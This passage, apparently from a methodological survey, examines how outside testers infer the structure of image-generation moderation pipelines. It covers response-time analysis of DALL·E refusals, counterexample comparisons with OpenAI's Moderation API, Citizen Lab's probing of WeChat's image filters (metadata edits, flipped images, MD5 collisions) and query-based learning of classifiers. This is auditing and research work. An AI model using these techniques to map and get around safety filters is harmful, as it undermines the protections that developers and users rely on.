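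A cache of earlier refusals could also explain the fast group, because the researchers had already sent the original terms once. But the same cache would have stored each altered term after its first refusal, so later repeats of that term should have been fast too. This argument is weaker if many servers kept separate caches, because then only terms that users sent often would be fast everywhere, and those probably include the names of political leaders.

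The published request counts are inconsistent. The paper reports five requests per pair and 100 requests in total, but five requests for each of the 25 pairs make 125, and five for each of the 50 spellings make 250. In the appendix to their published code, Villa and colleagues describe a smaller version with five pairs and five repetitions as 50 requests, which counts both spellings and implies 250 for the full experiment. If the true total was 100, each median is based on only two measurements.

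Villa and colleagues report t(48) = −8.31 (p < 0.001) for the difference between the groups. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, and the minus sign means that the original terms were faster. The 48 degrees of freedom equal 25 + 25 − 2, so the test apparently used one time per spelling and treated the spellings as two unrelated groups. The result corresponds to a gap of about 2.35 standard deviations (8.31 × √(1/25 + 1/25)).

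A paired test, with 24 degrees of freedom, would have suited the design better than the Student's t-test the study used. Student's t-test also assumes that the two groups have equal variance, which these did not. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the groups differed, because their response times did not overlap at all.

### A small late cluster in DALL·E 3

The results for DALL·E 3 were less clear. Villa and colleagues sent their multilingual test prompts through OpenAI's API and plotted the response times of 3,329 requests. Most refusals arrived within five seconds, while a successful image could take 15 seconds or more. A few refusals came much later, and their number rose slightly near 12.5 seconds, just after the most common time for a successful image. The researchers hypothesised that an image filter caused these late refusals.

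The position of the rise is a little odd, because accepted and refused pictures should take about equally long if they all pass through the same image filter. The refused pictures may have come from longer rewritten prompts, or there may have been too few of them to place the peak accurately. The paper reports no statistical test of whether the rise could be due to chance.

The fastest refusals also differed between the two systems, at 1.07 seconds for DALL·E 3 and under 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. Villa and colleagues suggest that either DALL·E 3 rewrote the prompt before any filtering or its early filter was slower. Their DALL·E 3 minimum comes from 4,001 observations and their DALL·E 2 minimum from 274. A larger sample is more likely to include a very fast refusal, so the true gap is probably no smaller than the one they measured. They do not explain how the 4,001 observations relate to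 the 3,329 requests on the chart.

But part of that gap may be unrelated to moderation, since the two models may have run on servers with different fixed delays. A tester can estimate each service's delay by timing a request that fails for another reason, such as an invalid image size, and then subtract it from that service's response times.

Villa and colleagues support the first explanation by noting that DALL·E 3 treats identical prompts inconsistently. They attribute this to the rewriting model and infer that the main text filter works on the rewritten prompt. However, image generation is also random, so an image filter could refuse one picture and accept the next. The inconsistency supports their order of stages only if the prompts that were sometimes accepted were refused early the other times, and the paper does not separate early from late refusals here.

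### Timing the steps inside ChatGPT

Internal messages that ChatGPT exposed let the researchers time two stages separately. The first ran from the first piece of the revised prompt to the message marking its end, and the second ran from that message until the image came back. Their first attempt to intercept the traffic made the service treat their browser as a bot and stop sending the live messages, so they recorded the traffic passively instead.

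For a baseline, they used harmless descriptions from COCO, a Microsoft collection of captioned photographs. Over 362 runs with GPT-4o as the rewriting model, rewriting nearly always took less than 4.8 seconds and image generation always took more. They chose this boundary by information gain, a method that picks the cut leaving the least uncertainty about whether a measured time belongs to rewriting or image generation.

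Only five rewriting times fell on the wrong side, which gave an F1 score of 0.99. This score combines precision P, the share of items assigned to a group that belong there, with recall R, the share of the group's members that the method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If each run supplied one duration of each kind, 367 durations lay above the boundary and 362 of them were image times, giving a precision of 0.986, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.993. These scores measure how well the boundary separates rewriting from generation in successful, harmless requests, not how accurately it locates a refusal.

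Villa and colleagues next used harmful prompts to provoke errors and compared 40 of them with the boundary. The exposed messages contained three kinds of error:

- "Content policy" errors stated that the request broke the policy. Their timing suggested an early text filter.
- "Rate limit" errors told the user to slow down. All of them came before an image would have been ready.
- "Dalle issue" errors reported only a problem while generating images. All of them came after 4.8 seconds, and the researchers hypothesised that an image filter caused them.

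The rate-limit errors are useful for testing the method, because a service has little reason to check a user's quota after it has generated the image.

The paper does not state whether its timings include rewriting, which affects what can be inferred about an error from the 4.8-second boundary. Suppose rewriting takes 3 seconds and an error is recorded at 6 seconds. If timing started after rewriting, a fast image could have been ready by then, so an image filter could explain the error. If timing started with rewriting, only 3 seconds of generation had passed. None of the baseline images was ready that soon, so an image filter probably could not explain the error.

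The "dalle issue" message also does not mention policy, and an ordinary fault in the generator could have produced it at the same late stage. The harmless runs could have tested this, because similar numbers of these errors among harmless and harmful prompts would suggest a technical fault. Villa and colleagues do not report that comparison or the number of errors of each kind. If 15 of the 40 were "dalle issue" errors, the true share that arrived early could still be as high as 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, even though all 15 arrived late.

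Repeating failed requests helps separate faults from blocks. In tests of image-editing services for *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), researchers retried requests three times after transient errors. This removed every technical error from the Google and OpenAI results. Alibaba's Qwen service kept returning some blocks with the code 404, which normally means that a web address was not found, and the researchers did not settle on a cause. A retry can also succeed because the generator makes a different picture that passes the image filter, so success does not prove that the first failure was technical.

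### The reconstructed pipeline

Villa and colleagues combined the timing results with their other tests, OpenAI's documents and earlier papers to draw one diagram of both DALL·E systems. Much of the diagram matches OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which lists refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers and blocklists for text, prompt rewriting, and classifiers for finished images. The comparison below lists the kinds of evidence for each stage separately.

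| Stage | Measured | Inferred | Documents and earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the language model (DALL·E 3 only) | Identical prompts sometimes got different results | A position before the main text filter | OpenAI lists refusals by ChatGPT |
| Prompt rewriting (DALL·E 3 only) | Its duration in ChatGPT | That it also precedes the main text filter in the programming interface | OpenAI lists it, including the removal of public figures' names |
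| Main text filter | In DALL·E 2, refusals of exact spellings within 0.25 seconds; in DALL·E 3, most refusals within 5 seconds | A blocklist in DALL·E 2; a filter with different rules in DALL·E 3 | OpenAI lists blocklists and text classifiers for DALL·E 3 |
| Embedding check | In DALL·E 2, slower refusals of altered spellings; in DALL·E 3, no separate timing | A comparison with embeddings of forbidden content | Earlier papers describe such checks; OpenAI's list for DALL·E 3 does not include one |
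| Image filter | In DALL·E 3, some late refusals and late errors | That a filter, and not a fault or delay, caused them | OpenAI describes classifiers for sexualised images and public figures |

The evidence is strongest for the image filter, but most of it comes from OpenAI. According to the system card, a classifier for sexualised content checked every image that DALL·E 3 produced. The classifier consisted of a CLIP image encoder and a small model that predicted a safety score. The late refusals fit this description and suggest that an image filter was still active when Villa and colleagues ran their tests. They could not have identified the type of classifier from the response times.

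The evidence is weakest for an embedding check in DALL·E 3. An embedding takes far less time to compute than a picture, so a refusal at that stage would take much the same time as one from the text filter just before it. Villa and colleagues place the check there because, by their account, DALL·E 3's text encoder is based on CLIP and earlier researchers had described filters that use CLIP embeddings. Neither reason establishes that OpenAI used such a check.

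The position of the text filter is also less certain than the diagram suggests. OpenAI's card describes classifiers that check messages between ChatGPT and its users, possibly before rewriting. The reconstruction places the main text filter after rewriting. Both may be right, since a service can check text at two points, but the reported times cannot show whether DALL·E 3 did so. The same paper's comparison tests examine whether the two DALL·E systems shared a filter, not where it was placed.

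A different set of prompts could plausibly have produced many more late refusals than Villa and colleagues saw, so the small late cluster also doesn't show that the image filter rarely blocked anything. In an internal test, OpenAI ran 500 prompts that it had previously found likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent of them, and the image-generation component refused another 29.0 per cent. The component therefore refused 145 of the 331 prompts that got past ChatGPT, or 44 per cent. Some of those 145 refusals may have come before the output classifier, which OpenAI names as one example of what refused requests in that component.

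### Other causes of a late refusal

Server load is the most obvious alternative explanation for differences in response time. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports the speed of several hosted image models but warns that the times reflect network delays, queues and how work is distributed among servers. The times also varied with the region and time of day. For these reasons, the paper advises against comparing them with the speed of local models.

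A queue would delay accepted images as well as refusals, and it would probably spread the late refusals over a wide range of times. It could have produced the rise near 12.5 seconds only if it held up text refusals for about as long as an image took to make, which is possible but would be a coincidence. A tester can check for a queue by mixing the test prompts, in random order, with harmless prompts and with prompts that a text filter reliably refuses. If the reliable refusals stay fast while other refusals arrive late, a queue is a poor explanation. Villa and colleagues alternated their requests in the DALL·E 2 experiment, but they describe no such control for the DALL·E 3 interface.

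Automatic retries are another possibility, and OpenAI documented one. When the classifier for sexualised content flagged a picture, the system sent the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with an instruction to steer the new picture away from such content, so the user would wait for two generations. With the invented times used earlier, a refusal after the second picture would arrive at about 20 seconds instead of 11.8. The observed rise is close to the normal time for one image, so a second generation probably did not cause it. Retries could still explain some unusually slow successes, which a tester might blame on a busy server. A tester's own software can create the same problem if it resends failed requests and reports only the total time.

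A check that runs before generation can also be slow. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a safety model that wrote out its reasoning took a median of about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 68 milliseconds for a model that returned only a label. If a service ran the slower kind of model before its image generator, refusing a prompt could easily take as long as generating a picture. Checks on finished images also vary widely in speed. *ReVision* (2026), which describes a system that edits unacceptable content out of generated pictures, reports a median of 1.6 seconds to inspect an image with a locally run model. Two models accessed over the internet took 7.2 and 8.2 seconds.

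All these comparisons assume that the stages run one after another, but developers can make them overlap. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks a language model's answer one sentence at a time. An average answer had 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds, but checking each chunk while the model writes the next can reduce the added delay to 36 milliseconds. An image service could similarly start a slow text check and the image generator together. If the text check then refused the prompt after eight seconds, the delay would wrongly suggest that an image filter had refused it. InGuard, described earlier, could cause the opposite error. Because it inspects a partly formed picture, its refusal could arrive early enough to be mistaken for a text filter's.

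Error codes can rule out some of these explanations if they identify a stage, but many do not. In the tests for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), the code for filtered content covered problems with the prompt, the internally generated image or both. Google's Nano Banana had no such code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as moderation after checking some by hand. Sorting refusals with the same code by response time might show whether they fall into early and late groups, but without controls for load and retries, it would not establish what caused the groups.

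### What formal tests add

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a more careful statistical design to look for prompt caching in language-model services. A service that caches prompts saves its work on one prompt and reuses it when another begins the same way. Reuse makes the reply faster, so if customers share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt.

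The researchers began with a null hypothesis, the claim that their test would try to reject. It held that the service did no caching, so prompts sent for a second time would take as long as new ones. They collected 250 times under each condition, in random order, and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each moment *t*, this test takes the share of replies that have arrived in each group, F_repeat(*t*) and F_new(*t*), and finds the largest gap in the expected direction:

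D = max over *t* of [F_repeat(*t*) − F_new(*t*)]

Unlike a t-test, it compares whole distributions and does not require them to follow a bell curve, so it suits response times, which often have long tails.

Gu and colleagues also set a strict significance level of 10⁻⁸. Most of their tests tried three numbers of preparatory requests, so they divided this level by three to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. They divided it by two again when they had times from both their own computer and the service's server. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. For one chat model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, they found that users within an organisation shared a cache but separate organisations did not. This matched the companies' documentation, which is evidence that the method works. The DALL·E study had no equivalent check on its late refusals.

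The DALL·E 2 result would nearly meet this standard. If the original and altered spellings took equally long on average, the original would be faster in about half the pairs. The chance of it being faster in all 25 is 1 in 2²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is slightly above the 10⁻⁸ level but far below the conventional 5 per cent. There is no comparable calculation for the slight rise in late refusals from DALL·E 3. To make one, a tester would have to choose the time window before seeing the data, then compare the number of refusals in it with the number expected from controls.

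A tester may get a very small p-value for the difference in response times between two groups of refusals and still misclassify many individual refusals. When Gu and colleagues used response times to detect caching, their average precision for identifying cached requests was around 0.8 at most of the services where they detected it, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5.

A service may have several filters even if all its refusals take equally long, because differences in processing do not always show up in response times. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported the number of cached tokens (pieces of text) with each response, so Gu and colleagues knew that caching had occurred, but they found no significant difference in response times. A service can also hide a difference deliberately. In one setting, *Mirage* (2026), a defence against this kind of leak, delays replies that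 would take about 44 milliseconds to match a target of 476. Villa and colleagues propose a similar delay for image refusals.

Gu and colleagues could use strings of random letters as prompts, which contain nothing for a moderation system to block. A test of the same size on an image service would need hundreds of refused requests, which could lead to the account suspensions described earlier.

### Newer image services

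There appears to be no published timing study of refusals at a commercial image service of 2026, and nobody can rerun the DALL·E experiments because the models have been retired. Villa and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can still reanalyse the recorded times. The closest later work, *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by Sun, Jie and Liu, covers a different leak, in generators that save computing by reusing partial results from similar prompts. In such a system, the time needed for an image also depends on what other people have recently requested, which would make early and late refusals harder to tell apart.

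The DALL·E 3 thresholds are unlikely to carry over to OpenAI's current systems. OpenAI gives no times for the safety checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5. Suppose the upstream language-model check takes 1 second, the reasoning model takes 10 seconds to check the inputs and another 10 to check the finished image, and generation takes 8. Refusals would then arrive after 1, 11 or 29 seconds. The reasoning used for DALL·E 3 would attribute the refusal at 11 seconds to an image filter, even though generation had not started.

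Testers can now check such an interpretation by using OpenAI's optional input and output labels to see how much the response times of the two kinds of refusal overlap. The times might also help to separate upstream refusals from later input blocks, which the documented labels do not distinguish. If refusals labelled as input blocks formed two clear groups, for example around 1 and 11 seconds, that would be some evidence of two separate checks before generation.

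## Tests that compare one filter with another

Response times can suggest where a filter sits in a pipeline, but they don't identify the filter. A tester with access to a second filter can send the same inputs to both and look for disagreements. Testers use a counterexample test to find out whether a closed service uses a particular filter that anyone can query, and a cross-version test to find out whether two closed services, usually from the same company, share a filter.

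A single input that a filter flags and a service accepts proves that the service doesn't use that filter to block everything it flags. A thousand prompts that the filter flags and the service rejects prove much less, because the service could be using a different filter that flags the same things. A prompt that the filter passes and the service rejects doesn't show whether the service uses the filter, because another stage may have blocked it.

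### OpenAI's Moderation API and DALL·E

Villa and colleagues ran a counterexample test by classifying their test prompts with the Moderation API, OpenAI's free public classifier, and comparing its flags with what the two DALL·E models had done with the same prompts.

| | Flagged by the Moderation API | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts DALL·E 2 accepted | 1 | 57 |
| Prompts DALL·E 2 rejected | 14 | 12 |
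| Prompts DALL·E 3 accepted | 19 | 1,731 |
| Prompts DALL·E 3 rejected | 344 | 1,308 |
| Revised prompts from accepted DALL·E 3 requests | 11 | 1,739 |

DALL·E 3 accepted 19 of the 363 flagged prompts. OpenAI might still have applied the API after prompt rewriting, which could have removed the offending content. The researchers therefore classified the revised prompts too, and the API flagged 11 that DALL·E 3 had already turned into images. They concluded that the API did not appear to influence rejections in DALL·E 3.

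That conclusion is too broad, because the counterexamples rule out only a hard gate, meaning a stage that rejects every prompt the API flags at its public threshold. DALL·E 3 could still use the same classifier with a higher threshold. OpenAI had not published the value of the API's threshold, but suppose it was 0.5 and DALL·E 3 rejected only prompts that scored above 0.9. Flagged prompts that scored between those values could then get through, and all 19 might have scored in that range. The highest score among the accepted prompts would set a lower limit on any such threshold. If one of them scored 0.99, any remaining possible gate would block almost nothing.

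The service might also use only some of the 11 API categories in the study. For example, if all 19 accepted prompts were flagged for violence, the service could still have refused other requests because of their score for sexual content. To rule out hard gates in all 11 categories, a tester needs an accepted prompt that the API flagged in each one.

The same table also limits the share of rejections that the API could have caused. A threshold below the public one would also have caught the 19 prompts, so any check that applied the same categories to the user's own text must have used a higher threshold. Such a check could have caused at most 344 of DALL·E 3's 1,652 rejections, or 21 per cent. Other checks must have stopped the remaining 1,308. There is no similar limit for a check on revised prompts, because the service did not return them for rejected requests.

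In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI wrote that it applied classifiers "such as our existing Moderation API" to messages between ChatGPT and its users. The study's counterexamples do not refute this account, because the researchers sent their large multilingual set through the programming interface, and OpenAI noted in the same card that ChatGPT and the programming interface sometimes had different safeguards. OpenAI may also have changed the system after it published the card in October 2023 and before the tests.

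DALL·E 2 accepted only one of the 15 flagged prompts, but that is enough to show that the filters differ if the acceptance was recorded correctly. If it had rejected that prompt too, the test would have found no difference, although the true acceptance rate for flagged prompts could still have been as high as 18 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level).

### Why flagged prompts failed more often

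DALL·E 3 rejected 94.8 per cent of the flagged prompts and 43.0 per cent of the others. For DALL·E 2 the rates were 93.3 and 17.4 per cent. Villa and colleagues suggest that a tester can detect a particular filter by statistical significance as well as by counterexamples. But a significant association shows only that flagged prompts are rejected more often than others, which would be true for any two filters that respond to harmful content.

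Language may add to the association. DALL·E 3 accepted noticeably more prompts in some languages that have little text online. OpenAI later replaced the model behind the Moderation API, and *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the replacement as more accurate, especially outside English, so the older model was presumably weaker in other languages. If the API and DALL·E 3 both missed more in the same languages, pooling all 27 languages would produce an association even if flags and outcomes were unrelated within each language. Comparing flagged and unflagged prompts separately in each language would remove this effect.

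Filters can also be linked through their training data. To train DALL·E 3's classifier for sexualised images, OpenAI at first labelled pictures by running their prompts through a text-based moderation API. The labels were unreliable because prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe pictures, so OpenAI corrected them with an image-analysis service from Microsoft. Some of the API's labelling patterns may have remained after the correction, in which case the image filter could agree with the API's flags even if the API never ran.

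A significance test would also overstate the amount of data, because a base prompt flagged and rejected in 20 languages would count 20 times. The 19 counterexamples might come from only a few of the 42 base prompts.

Anyone repeating the test should classify the prompts on the same days as the image requests and record the model version. The current model has recalibrated scores and extra categories, so a prompt that passed the old version may fail the new one. It also accepts images, and according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the response can identify whether text or an image triggered each category. A tester could therefore classify the pictures that a service delivers. If any were flagged, that would rule out the possibility that the service uses the public API to block every image it flags. A flag would not necessarily mean that moderation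 had failed. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger one, so the API evidently flags some harmless text on sensitive subjects.

### DALL·E 2 against DALL·E 3

Villa and colleagues sent 84 prompts from their multilingual set to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 to find out whether OpenAI had carried the older model's filters over to the newer one.

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
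| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 rejected | 11 | 18 |
| Revised prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted | 77 | 23 |

The 11 prompts that only DALL·E 2 accepted are weak evidence on this question, since DALL·E 3 could have kept the old filters and added new ones. The 8 that only DALL·E 3 accepted are more relevant, but rewriting might have removed whatever caused DALL·E 2 to reject them. To address this, the researchers sent DALL·E 2 the 100 revised prompts with the highest Moderation API toxicity scores among those DALL·E 3 had accepted. DALL·E 2 rejected 23 of them. The researchers concluded that the two filtering systems were distinct and that DALL·E 2's was not simply contained in DALL·E 3's.

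DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 disagreed on 19 of the 84 prompts, although they rejected similar numbers overall (26 and 29). Comparing only their overall refusal rates would have missed these disagreements.

Random refusals weaken the result for the 84 prompts. The published table gives one outcome per prompt, although DALL·E 3 did not always treat identical prompts alike. Suppose a single service always accepts 38 of the prompts, always rejects 10, and rejects the other 36 half the time. Testing it twice would, on average, give 47 prompts accepted both times, 19 rejected both times, and 9 in each of the mixed groups. The observed counts were 47, 18, 11 and 8. Random refusals would produce such counts only if many prompts were borderline, but the table alone cannot rule that out.

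The 23 rejected revised prompts are better evidence. A text filter with fixed rules should give the same result every time it checks the same text. If DALL·E 2 used such a filter to reject these prompts, DALL·E 3 could not have been running the same filter on its revised prompts. DALL·E 2 also seems to have been fairly consistent. In the blocklist experiment it kept rejecting the same terms, although the researchers had picked those terms because it rejected them. Sending the 23 prompts to DALL·E 2 several more times would have shown whether those rejections were stable.

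If DALL·E 2 also checked finished pictures, some of the 23 rejections may have come from that check. The two models produce different pictures from the same text, so a shared image filter could pass DALL·E 3's picture and block DALL·E 2's, even if their text filters were also identical. Response times might have helped distinguish text-filter rejections from image-filter rejections, but the table combines early and late rejections.

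The results make it likely that the two pipelines treated some of the same text differently. They are weaker evidence of which stage was responsible, and they don't show that the filters were unrelated. OpenAI wrote that its earlier work on DALL·E 2 had informed DALL·E 3's blocklists, and that it had extended the list of public figures after early trials. Two blocklists that shared 95 per cent of their entries could still produce such differences. The 23 per cent figure can't be used to estimate the overlap, because the researchers chose the most toxic revised prompts.

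Testers can run such comparisons only while a company keeps its old models available. OpenAI plans to remove GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 1 Mini from its API on 1 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so testers have until then to compare them with GPT Image 2.

### How Citizen Lab separated WeChat's image filters

Several years earlier, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had used comparisons like these to study another closed system, the censorship of pictures shared on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. No generator is involved, but an outside tester has much the same problem, because the only visible result is whether a picture reaches its audience. For *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018), the researchers posted pictures to Moments, WeChat's social feed, from an international account. After 60 seconds they checked whether an account registered to a mainland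 Chinese phone number could see them.

Researchers considered whether WeChat's filter matches exact files, reads the text in a picture, compares the picture with a stored list of forbidden images, or uses a classifier that recognises general subjects. Changing one property of a picture at a time distinguishes these mechanisms, because each ignores different changes.

File matching was the easiest filter to isolate, and Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) found it in WeChat's private and group chats. The researchers took a blocked picture and changed only its metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file. This left the picture looking the same but changed the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from all of its data. WeChat delivered the altered file once, then blocked it when they sent it again seconds later. The researchers inferred that WeChat checked each file's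 hash against a list immediately, analysed unfamiliar pictures in the background, and added the hashes of forbidden ones to the list. This would explain why the altered file got through only the first time.

Researchers tested whether WeChat recognized text in pictures by making pictures that contained only text. They used 876 keyword combinations that WeChat was blocking in group text chats, and WeChat removed the pictures of 309 of them from Moments. It must have been reading the text, because pictures made for the test could not have been on a list of forbidden images. The pictures of the other 567 combinations were not removed, which indicates that WeChat used a different keyword list for pictures, although its software may have misread some of the text.

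Citizen Lab used a kind of counterexample test to check whether WeChat censored pictures with a classifier. Tencent, WeChat's owner, sold a public service that recognised sensitive subjects such as weapons, but WeChat censored none of the sample pictures used to advertise it. The researchers then flipped 15 censored pictures left to right, which keeps the subject but moves nearly every pixel, and WeChat let all 15 through. As a control, they flipped Tencent's samples, and the public classifier still put them in the same categories. A filter that recognised subjects should still have censored the 15 flipped pictures, so the researchers concluded that WeChat compared pictures with a list of specific images.

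Text-recognition software often converts colour pictures to grey first, and the researchers designed test pictures to reveal which conversion formula a program used. Before relying on these pictures for WeChat, they tried them on Tesseract.js, an open-source program. Its source code contained a formula slightly different from all three of their candidates, and the test pictures detected the difference. WeChat's results fitted one of the three candidates, as did those of Tencent's public text-recognition service. The researchers said only that the two systems might share some of their design. The match supports little more than that, since other software uses the same formula.

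In the most convincing test in the two reports, Citizen Lab got WeChat to block a harmless image. Citizen Lab suspected that WeChat's hashes used MD5, a method with a known weakness that lets someone construct two different files with the same hash. The researchers made such a pair from a forbidden picture and their own logo. After they sent the forbidden picture, WeChat blocked the logo too. It's hard to see why any other filter would have blocked the logo.

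The researchers were less certain about whether WeChat shared its image list with Qzone, Tencent's blogging platform. Of 29 pictures that Qzone blocked, Moments blocked 24, and 27 were blocked on Moments, group chat or both. They gave three possible explanations: Tencent might tailor a list to each platform, one platform might have an older copy of a common list, or both might use the same list but process pictures differently before checking them. The last explanation resembles the effect of prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3, because a shared filter can produce different results when it receives different versions of the input.

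### Controls for a sound comparison

Repeating each input guards against random refusals. If two identical services each reject a prompt half the time, a single attempt on each will give different results half the time. With five attempts on each service, the chance that one rejects every time and the other accepts every time is 1 in 512.

But repeated attempts can also change the system under test. Citizen Lab researchers had earlier found less filtering in group chats than on Moments. They later realised that they had sent many of the pictures only once, which was enough to put the hashes on WeChat's list but not to see the block. When they retested, 107 of 111 censored pictures were blocked in both places. To measure how long hashes stayed on the list, they prepared 33 slightly different copies of each of six pictures, sent them all at the start, and then tested a different copy each day,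 because testing the same copy every day could have renewed its entry.

In a comparison, the tester also needs to alternate between services and shuffle the prompts. If a tester finishes with one service before starting the other and the developer updates a shared filter in between, the update will look like a difference between the services. Both services should receive exactly the same text. Villa and colleagues added instructions about translation to many of their DALL·E 3 prompts but not to those for DALL·E 2, so any comparison that included the longer versions would mix the effect of the instructions with the effect of the filters.

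A tester can use harmless baseline prompts, such as the photo captions from the DALL·E timing work, to measure how often each service fails for technical reasons. Harmless prompts can also be used the way Citizen Lab used its logo. Suppose a tester collects prompts that the Moderation API flags by mistake and matches them with similar prompts that it passes. If a closed service rejects the wrongly flagged ones far more often, harmful content cannot be the reason, and a shared or closely related classifier is a good explanation. At the false-positive rate that Kim and colleagues measured, 5 in 2,400, a tester would have to screen about 48,000 harmless prompts to find 100 that are wrongly flagged.

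Finally, the tester should fix the hypothesis before seeing any results, including which text the filter supposedly checks, which categories and threshold it uses, and which kind of disagreement counts against it. These choices can change the result considerably. In the Qzone comparison, a broader definition of a match raised agreement from 83 to 93 per cent. The tester should also decide in advance how many counterexamples are needed to reject the hypothesis. For the revised prompts, Villa and colleagues decided that one would be enough, which is correct if the services and the records are free of errors. If one result in 100 is wrong for some unrelated reason, a test of 100 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false counterexample. Requiring several counterexamples, each confirmed by repeated tests, would make wrongly rejecting the hypothesis much less likely.

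## Estimating rules and thresholds from accepted and rejected requests

Comparison tests need a second filter that anyone can query. Without one, a tester can only send requests, record which ones the service accepts, and try to work out the rule that separates accepted requests from rejected ones. Computer scientists call each such request a membership query because the response shows whether the input belongs to the rejected set.

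A yes-or-no answer at best halves the number of rules still possible, so identifying one rule among *N* can take log₂ *N* queries or more. Suppose a filter rejects prompts above a certain length, and the limit is one of 1,024 possible values. A tester can start in the middle, halve the remaining range each time, and find the limit in ten queries. The search is this short only because the tester already knows that the rule is a length limit. If the filter could accept or reject each of the 1,024 lengths independently, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and the tester would have to try every length.

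### Learning a classifier by queries

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) analysed a spammer who sends messages to a test account to learn how its spam filter classifies messages. They assumed that the filter never changes and always gives the same message the same result. They also assumed that the spammer knows which features the filter uses, can set them freely, and starts with one blocked message and one accepted message.

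Their main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold:

*w* · *x* > *T*

If the features vary continuously, the spammer can change the blocked message one feature at a time until it matches the accepted one. One of these changes will get the message accepted, which proves that the changed feature has a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature finds the boundary, and similar searches on the other features give their weights relative to the first feature's weight.

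The weights are only relative because multiplying all of them and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision. For example, a filter accepts exactly the same messages if its weights are doubled and its threshold is raised from 0.5 to 1.0. A tester can therefore use yes-or-no answers to locate the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, but can't work out the threshold the developer set without also knowing how the filter computes its score.

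Words are harder to study than continuous features because a word is either present or absent. A pure blocklist is still easy to learn in theory, with one query per candidate word, because any listed word causes a block by itself. But for a linear filter that weighs many words together, Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

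They also tried their method on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words, a typical successful run took about 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. Across all their word lists, 16 per cent of the runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other never found a word that changed the answer. The aim was only to find an accepted message close to the original spam, which requires knowing much less than the whole rule.

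Queries reveal far more when the service returns a score. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models of several types, including logistic regression, which turns a weighted total into a probability *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + *β*

Each returned probability gives one linear equation in the unknown weights *w* and the constant *β*. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. Suppose a model has one feature, and the service returns 0.27 when *x* is 1 and 0.73 when *x* is 3. The log-odds are then about −1 and 1, so *w* is 1, *β* is −2, and the probability passes 0.5 when *x* is 2. A tester who saw only "accepted" at 1 and "rejected" at 3 would know just that the boundary lies between them.

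Tramèr and colleagues used the scores returned by two-class models to copy them, and needed 41 queries on average to make a copy that agreed with the original on every test input. Lowd and Meek's method, which doesn't use scores, needed about 2,050. For small neural networks, 108,200 label-only queries per model produced copies that agreed with the originals on 98 to 99 per cent of inputs. Rounding the scores to two decimal places weakened the score-based method, but it still did much better than labels alone. Imagen's optional safety scores have one decimal place, coarser than any rounding Tramèr and colleagues tried.

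### Why a moderation pipeline doesn't fit

The methods in both papers need error-free answers, but image services often give inconsistent ones. If each answer in the ten-query search had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only 35 per cent of the time. A single wrong answer sends a binary search into the wrong half of the range, and the search cannot recover. A tester can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this works badly near the boundary, where the service accepts and refuses the same prompt about equally often. Lowd and Meek left noisy filters and frequently retrained ones as open questions.

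The tester also doesn't control what the later stages receive. Tramèr and colleagues considered a milder version of this problem, in which the service converts the user's input into features before classifying it. Lowd and Meek's search methods no longer worked in that setting, but training a copy on the service's answers still worked for the linear models. That conversion always produced the same features from the same input, whereas prompt rewriting and image generation can turn the same prompt into different texts and pictures.

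Unlike a single classifier, a chain of stages rejects a request if any stage blocks it, so pieces of several boundaries form the edge of the accepted region. A search for that edge finds whichever stage blocks first, which may depend on the direction of the search. A tester who fits a single linear rule to the resulting points will get weights that match none of the actual filters. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models combining the predictions of several others would be harder to copy, but they did not test this.

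Even the typical spam-filter search would take 119,000 image requests, and the developer could change the pipeline or suspend the account long before it finished.

### What the Stable Diffusion filter shows about acceptance data

For one historical image filter, the safety filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4, researchers can compare what outside tests might have shown with what the code contained. The code was public in 2022, but the developers had published the forbidden concepts only as embeddings. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) explained the code and recovered the concepts.

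The filter uses CLIP to convert each finished picture into an embedding *v* of 768 numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity between *v* and 17 stored embeddings, each made from a word or short phrase. It replaces the picture with a black one if

cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ for any *i* from 1 to 17,

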